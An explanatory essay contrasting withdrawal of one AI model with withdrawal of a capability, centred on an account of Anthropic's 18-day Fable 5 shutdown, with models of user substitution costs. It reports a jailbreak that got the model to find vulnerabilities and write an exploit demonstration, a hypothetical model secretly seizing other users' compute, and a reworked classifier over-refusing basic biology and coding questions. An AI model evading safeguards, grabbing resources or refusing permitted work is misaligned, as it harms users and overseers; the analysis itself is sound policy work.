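# Withdrawing one AI model versus withdrawing a capability that many providers offer

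## What is the difference between withdrawing a model and withdrawing a capability?

An AI model is a program that a developer has trained on large amounts of data to do tasks such as answering questions, writing software or translating. Developers often withdraw models, usually because newer ones have replaced them but occasionally because a new model has caused trouble. A capability is the ability to do a given kind of task at or above a stated level. Withdrawing a capability would mean withdrawing every system that has it, whereas withdrawing one model leaves other models running.

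Withdrawing a model removes one company's product, while withdrawing a capability removes every AI system that can do the same thing, whoever made it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdrew two models on 12 June 2026, when it disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers to comply with a US government directive and left its other models running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would withdraw a capability, though it targets systems more powerful than a chatbot and has not become law. The bill names no product. It would ban any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities at or above the human level over a broad range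 of tasks, and a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

The chatbot's users can turn to an older model from the same company, a rival's model, or one they download and run themselves. When these substitutes do the same task well, switching off any one model causes little disruption. But they also make it harder for the government to withdraw the capability, since it has to close each of them as well.

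### Who can switch off what

Training a model fixes its weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the mathematical parameters that let the model process an input and produce an output. The weights are stored in files. Anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model, and everyone else has to ask someone who has both.

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls. People use it through a website or an app, and other companies' software uses it through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests to the model and returns its answers. Users never have a copy of the weights, so the host can end access for one account or for everybody by refusing their requests.

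An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, as Meta has done with Llama and Alibaba with Qwen. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer shut the model off for everyone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such releases as one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. The host of a closed model can also correct a fault for all its users at once, whereas a corrected open-weight model helps only those who install it.

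Some users of open-weight models can still be cut off. The largest models take a great deal of computing power and skill to run, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, so many people will rent access from a company that runs the model for them. In *Deployment Corrections*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) argue that most large-scale use of AI takes place in the data centres of a few cloud companies, which could detect a harmful deployment and shut it down even where the developer could not. A cloud company can close its own service, and a government can press it to do so, but neither can do much about a copy on a private machine.

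A provider, as the term is used here, is any organisation that gives others access to a model, whether or not it trained the model. This includes both the developer of a hosted model and a cloud company that rents out somebody else's open-weight model. The EU's AI Act uses a narrower definition, given in the European Commission's *Article 3*, in which a provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The wider definition is more useful for discussing withdrawals because the cloud company can also stop offering the model.

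### The two withdrawals defined

Let *S* be the set of AI systems that people can use at a given time. A capability is a task with a performance threshold θ. If *p*(*x*) is system *x*'s score on the task, the systems that have the capability are the members of *S* with *p*(*x*) ≥ θ.

A model withdrawal removes only one named model *m* from *S*, while a capability withdrawal removes every model in *S* that scores θ or more. After a capability withdrawal, users can only use systems that score below θ or take the no-AI option and do the task without an AI model.

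Withdrawing *m* therefore removes the capability only if *p*(*x*) < θ for every other *x* in *S*, since a single substitute that meets the threshold keeps the capability available. If *m* is the only system that meets it, withdrawing the model also withdraws the capability, and the company can do what the government wanted on its own.

The answer therefore depends on where the threshold is. The invented scores below show, out of 100, how well four models find security flaws in a set of test programs. Suppose the developer of model A has decided to withdraw it.

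| | Score | θ = 60 | θ = 80 | θ = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the newest hosted model | 92 | passes | passes | passes |
| B, a rival's hosted model | 84 | passes | passes | fails |
| C, an older model from A's developer | 71 | passes | fails | fails |
| D, an open-weight model | 64 | passes | fails | fails |
| Does withdrawing A remove the capability? | | no | no | yes |
| What must a capability withdrawal close? | | A, B, C, D | A, B | A |

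The threshold also determines whose cooperation a government needs. At 90, the government needs one company to cooperate. At 80, it needs two, and the rival may be in another country. At 60, it has to deal with D, whose weights are already on other people's computers.

Much of the dispute over a capability ban is therefore about the threshold θ. Del Schlangen's article in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, and that the sponsors' own account implies as much. If that is right, the bill targets the left-hand column of the table, and a law about future machines would require the withdrawal of present ones. A different problem arises when a law ties the threshold to the best current systems. The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that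 match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Under such a rule, a new model that scored 97 would push A below the threshold, even though A would find as many flaws as before and nobody would have withdrawn anything. Such a threshold measures rank, so it is a poor guide to what people can still do.

A model's score can also change after release. Users can fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further on examples they choose. Tse and colleagues conclude that assessors should therefore rate such a model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it, not by how it performs on the day of release. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about hosted models, which can gain abilities when users connect them to new tools or to software that lets them work through long tasks unaided. If somebody fine-tuned D from 64 to 82, a government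 that had closed A and B to end the capability at 80 would not have ended it. Sanders and Casar anticipate this with the words "can easily be modified". To account for such changes, an enforcer has to estimate what each model could become, which is much harder than testing what it does now.

Membership of *S* also varies with place and time. A model that one country blocks stays available elsewhere, and *S* grows as new models are released, so a capability that disappeared with model A can return with another provider's model E. Legal terms hardly address any of this. The AI Act defines both "recall" and "withdrawal" in terms of one AI system at a time. Recall covers taking the system out of service or disabling its use, and withdrawal means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market.

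### How far a developer can go with its own model

The mildest form of model withdrawal is to remove a model from the consumer app but keep it available to software developers. In January OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from its ChatGPT app on 13 February, with no change to the API at that time. It retired GPT-5.1 from the app in March on the same terms, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Someone who lost access to GPT-4o in ChatGPT could therefore still have been using it, perhaps unknowingly, in another company's product. Removal from an app can also be reversed. OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4o once, when it released GPT-5, and restored it after paying users asked for more time.

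A developer can also remove the model from every service. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* describes four stages for a model at Anthropic: active, legacy when updates stop, deprecated once the company has set an end date, and retired, when requests to it fail. Versions that customers fine-tuned from the model tend to disappear at the same time. The developer still has the weights in storage, though, and can start the model again. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it can offer past models again.

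Only deleting the weights is irreversible, and only if no copy survives elsewhere. Even deletion doesn't affect the other models in *S*. If A's developer destroyed every copy of A, the capability at a threshold of 80 would still be available, because B still passes.

O'Brien and colleagues fill in the ground between doing nothing and deletion. They use the term deployment corrections for the measures that a developer can take when a model turns out, after release, to be dangerous, and they model the procedure on the way security teams respond to computer intrusions. Their toolkit has five categories:

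1. User-based restrictions shut out particular people or groups, or everyone who is not on an approved list.
2. Access frequency limits cap the number of requests, users or applications that the model serves.
3. Capability or feature restrictions weaken the model itself. The developer can filter its outputs, cut the amount of text it can take in at once, or train it further so that it no longer helps with, say, the design of a pathogen.
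4. Use case restrictions forbid high-stakes applications or cut the model off from outside tools.
5. Shutdown includes taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, destroying it, and a moratorium on its return until independent reviewers approve.

Developers can combine these approaches. In one of the paper's examples, someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer keeps the model running for a list of safety-critical customers, while everyone else goes back to the previous generation. The older model is a fallback model, one that a developer or customer keeps ready to take over.

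The third category's name is misleading here, because restricting a capability there means pushing one model's score below the threshold. This affects the world's supply of the capability no more than withdrawing the model would, and it may have less effect. O'Brien and colleagues caution that a common training method, in which human ratings of a model's answers shape its later behaviour, steers the model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability.

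All five categories act on one developer's models, at most including its older versions, and all of them require control over access. The paper therefore leaves out open models, for which it calls the restrictions "largely unenforceable". In one of its invented scenarios, a model secretly takes over other users' requests to gain computing power for a task of its own. Its developer shuts it down and declines to bring back earlier versions until it has checked them for the same tendency. The developer then presses the rest of the industry to agree that, until a suitable test exists, no existing model with more than 70 per cent of the withdrawn model's training computation should have internet access and nobody should release a new one of that size. This last step is a partial capability withdrawal, with training computation standing in for the score *p*(*x*). The developer can take the other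 steps on its own authority, but for this one it has to persuade its competitors. The scenario is a thought experiment from 2023, so it is not evidence of whether they would agree.

### Three meanings of "reversible"

Whether one can reverse the release of an AI system depends on what one wants back.

One may want to end access. With a hosted model the provider can do so; with an open-weight model nobody can do so completely.

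Users seldom have to return to their earlier way of working when one model is withdrawn, because a substitute does the job, but they must when a capability is withdrawn, and the return may be slow. A firm that let its translators go when it adopted a chatbot would need time to rehire them. O'Brien and colleagues advise customers in safety-critical fields to prepare for a shutdown with an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators, and they expect dependence to deepen as more people use a model for more sensitive work. By contrast, they note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled Galactica, its language model for scientific text, after three days, before other products had come to rely on them.

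Another aim may be to undo harm that has already happened. Suppose again that a user has obtained a pathogen design from a model. The developer can close the account, but if the user has already circulated the design, O'Brien and colleagues consider containment to have failed. New restrictions can then only prevent similar cases.

From here on, "reversible" means that somebody can end access. Ending access should be enough when the harm stops once the model is withdrawn and the substitutes are sound. It is not enough when the substitutes have the same fault. It also comes too late on a first critical try, which is the first deployment in which an alignment failure would be catastrophic and nobody could correct it afterwards. An alignment failure occurs when a system pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would reject.

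## What happened when a leading model was switched off for 18 days?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break into a system. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of vetted organisations in its Project Glasswing, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for everyone else and had added safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking.

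By Friday night Anthropic had shut off both models for every customer. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account on the DeepLearning.AI site, calls this the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. Much of the argument that followed was about whether it made sense to withdraw Fable 5 when other models could do what had alarmed the government.

### From release to shutdown

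Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, two people familiar with Amazon told Fortune (2026). At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

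A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not say what the threat was. Anthropic did not do so. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model, inside or outside the United States. Because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, it disabled the models for everybody. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

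The government had formally restricted access only for foreigners, but a practical difficulty turned the restriction into a worldwide withdrawal. Officials seem to have wanted this result. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night and said the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick answered that this was the goal.

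Other models stayed available, including those from rival companies. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the directive did not affect Claude Opus 4.8, the latest of Anthropic's less powerful models. Someone who had switched from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 on Tuesday could switch back on Friday night.

### A letter to one company

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The letter gave two grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as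 China and Russia. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and an export-control expert said the department had never used the interim-control power before, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Such letters are quick to issue. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that, unlike licence applications, they do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that this one had no interagency review (S&P Global, 2026).

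The legal basis was weaker, because users of a hosted model receive only its answers. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which hold that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and to a bill in Congress that would be unnecessary if the department already had this power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to treat remote use of a model as a release of technology. It suggests that the department's best reply would be distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers and so gains some of the technology. It doubts that this would be enough, since the export rules do not control compiled software merely because someone could reverse-engineer it with great effort. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. The government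 withdrew the controls a week later.

The letter named two models and bound one company, Anthropic. It worked so quickly because Anthropic is American and hosts its own models. The export rules also exempt software already in wide circulation, as Harvard Law Review notes. Anthropic might have tried to use that exemption for Fable 5, but it seems to fit an open-weight model far better.

### The return

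Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's office for testing AI models, found the first changes inadequate and asked for more.

On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter left Fable 5 restricted and that Lutnick reserved the right to change both the list and the licence requirement. On 30 June he withdrew all the controls. Anthropic restored Fable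 5 on its own services worldwide on 1 July, after 18 full days without it, and the cloud companies that resell it followed.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained with the government's involvement to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. It also raises more false alarms than before, especially during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days users were complaining that the model refused basic biology questions and had become more restrictive about code. Anthropic said it would work on distinguishing misuse from legitimate requests.

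Anthropic also promised government testers quick notice of serious jailbreaks, computing power for joint research, and earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security. These commitments apply to models it had not yet released, so they may outlast any effect of the classifier.

### What the recall achieved

Anthropic argued that the recall had achieved very little. It repeated the tasks in Amazon's report with other models and found that many weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the single exploit demonstration, and the company lists eight, including the older and weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the government withdrew one of at least nine models that could do the task that set off the recall.

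Anthropic chose the models, ran the tests and had an interest in the answer, but several security specialists had reached much the same view before it published the results. Anthropic had shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the model only what a normal defender would ask. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter to the administration, described in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The signatories wrote that GPT-5.5, Kimi 2.7 and Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models could replicate the capability, and that the shutdown had taken the best tools from defenders. The letter had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Many signatories also had a stake, since they use these models in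 their work.

Officials gave several reasons for acting, most of which did not depend on the exploit demonstration. The first was the abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. Anthropic likewise says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities, so its safety depended on its safeguards, and Amazon had got past one of them within three days.

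A second reason was the risk, cited in Lutnick's letter, that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. The administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation which the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said that the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had cut it off without needing the threat. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had got into Mythos, citing a person familiar with the matter. Anthropic said that the White House never raised this with it.

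Officials also said that they no longer trusted the company to act. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other officials called the controls a last resort after hours of talks. People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything, and say that the first call included a demand to remove the model but no technical details. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) helps to explain the officials' anger. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation on new models, and the government had told Anthropic that this release would be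 its first test.

Anthropic and the government were largely answering different questions. Anthropic compared the outputs that Amazon had obtained with what other models could produce, while officials worried about what somebody might obtain next. The comparison with Haiku 4.5 does not settle the second question, and Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. Evidence of how far the bypass went would settle it. Fox Business reports that administration officials said the testers had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the stronger model. Stamos told Axios that Amazon was making no such claim, and Anthropic says that nobody has yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Kessler testified that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but neither S&P Global nor Axios reports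 any results from it. On the published evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about the bypass that Amazon found. The government's fear of a wider one was reasonable, though nobody has shown that such a bypass existed in June.

The repair is also odd given the reason for the recall. When a user tries Amazon's technique on the restored Fable 5, the new classifier will nearly always send the task to Opus 4.8 instead. If the tests are right, Opus 4.8 is one of the models that can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration.

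Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for jailbreak severity with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its first criterion is capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. A jailbreak scores low if weaker, widely available models already offer the same thing, which is how Anthropic would have wanted officials to judge Amazon's finding. This is a sensible way to decide whether recalling one model is worthwhile. But as more providers offer a dangerous capability, a jailbreak that unlocks it in any one model counts as less serious, even though attackers have more ways to get it.

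### Where the users went

The most detailed figures on usage come from *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), published on the site yage.ai. It uses daily traffic from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers can reach hundreds of models from different companies. The unit is the prompt token, a small piece of the text that users send to a model. The analysis concludes that Anthropic lost ground during the ban and that Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, gained most of it. Its figures for five of the eight companies that it lists, in per cent of weekly traffic, are:

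| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax | 12.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 | 11.3 |
| OpenAI | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9 | 24.5 | 25.3 | 22.1 |

Anthropic's share fell 3.1 points from the week it launched Fable 5, but 1.5 points from the week before. OpenRouter's total traffic grew from about 24 trillion tokens in the first week, before the launch, to 32 trillion by the end of the ban, so Anthropic's own traffic rose from roughly 4.6 trillion to 5.6 trillion. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, lost 4.3 points between the second and fourth weeks, though no government had ordered it to switch off a model.

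GLM also started above zero. The analysis's daily table shows the older GLM-5.1 handling around 63 billion tokens a day in early June, between 1 and 2 per cent of the total. But the eight shares for the second week add up to 99.9 per cent, which leaves no room for GLM-5.1. These shares therefore overstate GLM's growth, though it was real.

The daily figures are better evidence than the weekly ones of whether people left Fable 5 for GLM. GLM's traffic fell after Fable 5 was switched off, to between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day from Saturday 13 June to Monday 15 June. It should have risen immediately if people had moved to GLM. It jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday 16 June, the day the analysis says Z.ai announced a new model, GLM-5.2, and to 600 billion the next day. A Kapook article on the open-weight models of those weeks dates the release three days earlier, but whichever date is right,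 GLM-5.2 had no traffic on OpenRouter before the 16th.

Developers had reason to try GLM-5.2 whether or not Fable 5 was available. It cost about a tenth as much, and *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* reports that it came second only to Opus 4.8 on three tests of long coding tasks. The ban may still have helped it. According to Kapook, Z.ai (Zhipu's other name) released the model at 5:21 p.m., echoing the time of the order, although the model wasn't built in response to the ban. News outlets then covered the two stories together. Because the release and the ban came within days of each other, the effect of this publicity on GLM's growth can't be separated from the effects of price and quality.

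OpenRouter's users are also a poor sample of everyone who uses AI. They are mostly developers who chose a service that makes switching easy, and OpenAI, one of the largest companies in the field, had under 5 per cent of the traffic in every week of the table. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026), by the investment research firm Sacra, estimates that Chinese open-weight developers' share of OpenRouter's usage rose from about 2 per cent in mid-2025 to over 50 per cent a year later. GLM's rise continued a shift that was well under way before the ban. Sacra also estimates GLM-5.2's usage at about 570 billion tokens a day, which supports the finding that the model kept its users, but Sacra has no figures on where those users came from.

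The traffic fits the claim that withdrawing a model does little harm when good substitutes exist. OpenRouter's total rose from 29 trillion tokens in the launch week to 32 trillion in the week after and stayed there, so there is no sign that its users gave up on AI models while Fable 5 was unavailable. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and few firms had time to build anything on it. *Quantitative Analysis* cites the research firm Forrester's similar judgement that companies had not yet integrated the model deeply and that the direct loss was limited. Still, the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Withdrawing a model that customers had relied on for a year would be a harder test of the claim.

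### A capability with one provider

Mythos 5, by contrast, may have had no substitute outside Anthropic at the highest level of skill. Stamos told Axios that only Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, could turn a proof of concept (code showing that someone can exploit a flaw) into a fully autonomous attack. By that standard, switching off Anthropic's models comes close to withdrawing a capability, and the government did it with a letter to one company. This is uncertain, because Anthropic said that the directive did not affect its other models but did not say whether those included Mythos Preview. Joshua Saxe, another signatory of the open letter, told Reuters that Mythos was almost certainly the best model for finding bugs but only an incremental advance on models that were already open.

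That was possible because there was only one provider, and officials could see that OpenAI was about to become the second by launching GPT-5.6. At the government's request, OpenAI released the model on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, and a wider release followed in July. An administration official had already told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government first. This amounts to a rule about a capability, since it applies to any developer whose model reaches that level, but the official did not say how to determine which models do. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish technical thresholds so that every developer would know where the controls begin.

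OpenAI, like Anthropic, is an American company that hosts its own models, and it complied. The department would have had much less power over a Chinese developer, or over anyone who had already downloaded the weights. Stamos thought that open Chinese models were not far behind Fable 5 in analysing security flaws. How long such a gap usually lasts matters a lot for a rule like this.

The government never tried to withdraw the lesser capability that Amazon had reported, because officials regarded the other models with that capability as acceptable. Withdrawing it would have meant shutting off Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and every other model that could write the demonstration, and recovering every copy of Kimi K2.7. The 18-day shutdown therefore provides no evidence about how hard that would have been.

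## Who bears the cost when one model is withdrawn?

When a provider withdraws a model *m*, each user loses *v*(*m*) − *v*(*b*) every month, where *v*(*m*) is the monthly value the user gets from *m* after paying for it and *v*(*b*) is the monthly value of the best substitute *b* on the same terms. Each user also bears a one-time switching cost *c*.

A hypothetical translation agency earns $1,000 a month using model A, after fees. It would earn $940 using a rival's model B and $400 without AI. Moving to B would cost it $300, mostly for rewriting its instructions and checking B's first translations. If A's developer withdrew A and the agency switched to B, it would lose $1,020 over the first year. If a government closed both models, the agency would lose $7,200 over that year and would also have to rehire translators.

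The gap between *v*(*m*) and *v*(*b*) can be negative because people often stay with a product out of habit. A user who has to leave A may find that B suits them better.

### Adding up the loss over many users

Economists often add up such losses with the logit model of choice. In this model each user gives every option *j*, including the no-AI option, a score

*u*(*j*) = *q*(*j*) − *α* · *f*(*j*) + *ε*(*j*)

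and picks the option with the highest score. Here *q*(*j*) is the option's quality, on which all users agree, and *f*(*j*) is its price. The number *α* is users' sensitivity to price, or how far the score drops for each extra dollar. The last term, *ε*(*j*), is the user's personal taste for the option, which the model treats as random.

If tastes follow a particular bell-like curve (the type I extreme value distribution), each option has a weight equal to *e* raised to the power *q*(*j*) − *α* · *f*(*j*), and its share of all choices is its weight divided by *W*, the sum of all the weights. Users' surplus is what they gain beyond what they pay. For the average user it equals (1/*α*) · ln *W* plus a constant, where ln is the natural logarithm and dividing by *α* converts scores into dollars. Removing options with a combined share *s* shrinks *W* to (1 − *s*) · *W*, so

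change in surplus = (1/*α*) · ln(1 − *s*).

The result is negative because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. When *s* is small, the loss is about *s*/*α*, but it grows without limit as *s* approaches 1.

In an example market, four providers each have 24.5 per cent of choices and the no-AI option has the remaining 2 per cent. Losses are in units of 1/*α*, so if *α* is 0.05 per dollar, one unit is $20. Withdrawing the first provider's models costs the average user 0.28 units, since ln(0.755) is −0.28. Withdrawing the second provider's models costs a further 0.39, the third's 0.65 and the fourth's 2.58, for a total of 3.91. The fourth withdrawal therefore costs about nine times as much as the first, and all four together cost about fourteen times as much. The fourth costs so much because by then 92 per cent of users are with the last provider and have only the no-AI option left.

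These ratios do not depend on *α*, but they depend on the no-AI share, which is hard to measure. If it were 10 per cent instead of 2, with the four providers still equal, the loss from withdrawing all four would be nine times the loss from withdrawing one. The estimate for withdrawing all four is also a long extrapolation, because nobody has seen users lose all four. The formula leaves out switching costs, which add to the loss for everyone who has to move.

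The logit model assumes that users of a withdrawn option spread over the remaining options in proportion to their shares. In the example, each of the three surviving providers would gain the same number of the first provider's users, and very few users would stop using AI. The table shows what happens if this assumption is wrong, with the same starting market shares in all three columns.

| Cost in units of 1/*α* | Users spread in proportion | Providers are close substitutes | Each user considers one provider |
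|---|---|---|---|
| First withdrawal | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| Second | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| Third | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Fourth | 2.58 | 3.61 | 0.98 |
| All four | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.91 |

The middle column uses a nested logit, which groups the four providers and treats them as closer substitutes for each other than for the no-AI option. The parameter *σ* measures how much closer. At 0 the model is the plain logit, and just under 1 the providers are nearly interchangeable. The column uses 0.78, which *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) estimated for a different grouping. In this column the last withdrawal costs 58 times as much as the first.

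In the right-hand column, a quarter of users consider only the first provider, another quarter only the second, and so on. Each group would go without AI if its provider's models disappeared. Every withdrawal then does the same amount of harm, and the first no longer does only a little. An observer can't determine from market shares alone which column describes the real market, and also needs to know where users go when the options change.

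### Where users go

The best evidence comes from launches, which show where a new model's users come from. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracks daily usage of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 and examines three launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell immediately, while usage of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama did not visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro quickly became popular without any obvious loss to other models, which Fradkin takes as a sign that some launches expand the market.

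Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) replaced that preliminary study with a larger one, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, which follows OpenRouter to December 2025 and adds records of firms' usage on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They found that the fall in use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matched the rise in use of 3.7. Users moved from 3.7 to Claude 4 Sonnet in the same way, although a substantial number stayed with 3.7.

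If users spread in proportion to market shares, each new Sonnet would have taken users from all the popular models. The pattern is closer to the middle column of the table, where the group of close substitutes is one developer's models. Someone who lost a Sonnet model would probably have gone to another Sonnet. But people who moved at a launch chose to, while a withdrawal also forces out people who had reasons to stay. Both results also depend on nothing else having shifted demand in the same weeks, which would not have held for the Fable 5 ban because GLM-5.2 was released at nearly the same time.

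Lisk's paper extends the evidence to February 2026, with 27 weeks of OpenRouter data on 53 models. Because the price of any one model hardly changes, Lisk combined the models into 20 products by company and tier and estimated how demand for each responds to the others' prices. When one product's price rises by 1 per cent, demand rises by about 0.126 per cent for another product in the same group (open or proprietary), but by only 0.008 per cent for a product in the other group. Substitution is thus about 15 times stronger within a group than between groups, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 10 to 49.

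By this estimate, users who lost a proprietary model would mostly switch to other proprietary models. But Lisk sorted the market into only two groups, so the estimate cannot show whether Claude users prefer other Claude models. Lisk also had to assume that OpenRouter's recorded usage was half of the potential market. Changing that assumption greatly affected the estimated price sensitivity but barely affected the ratio.

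Prices also suggest that many users do not see open models as equal replacements for closed ones. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80 per cent of OpenRouter's monthly tokens on average, at about six times the price of open models. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open models cost roughly 90 per cent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. They suggest that benchmarks may miss differences in quality, or that users may distrust open models over privacy, brand or support. This reluctance may have weakened, as Sacra estimates that Chinese open-weight developers had passed half of OpenRouter's usage by mid-2026. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, still reports a 90 per cent price gap in its 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives* version, and no single model that leads in every use.

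Fradkin found that all four apps he examined, two for programming and two for chat, used a mix of models. This doesn't show that any particular user is ready to switch, because an app's total combines the choices of many people. The Azure records are more informative because they follow individual firms. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to about 50 per cent in mid-2025. Even among those firms, most sent over 90 per cent of their usage to a single model, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that they were mostly experimenting. If their model had been withdrawn in mid-2025, about half of the firms would therefore have had to adopt a replacement from scratch, and many of the others had only tried one out.

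Neither dataset represents the whole market. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1 per cent of all language-model usage, and the developers who use it switch models unusually easily. The Azure firms used mainly OpenAI models and may be more typical of large companies.

### The provider's loss and the public's

In the worked example, when the first provider withdraws its models, 97 per cent of its users go to its three rivals and 3 per cent go without AI. Each rival's share rises from 24.5 to 32.5 per cent. If all four charge the same price, the rivals collect 97 cents of every dollar the first provider loses. For the public, this is mostly a transfer from the first provider's shareholders and staff to those of its rivals. The cost to the public is users' lost surplus, switching costs, and the small amount of business that disappears.

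Users' lost surplus can be large compared with the provider's lost revenue, depending on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of its business that a provider loses when it raises its price by 1 per cent. In the example, the formula puts users' loss at about a fifth of the provider's lost revenue if the elasticity is 4, and at nearly four-fifths if it is 1.11. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 1.11, using day-to-day price differences between companies that offer the same open model.

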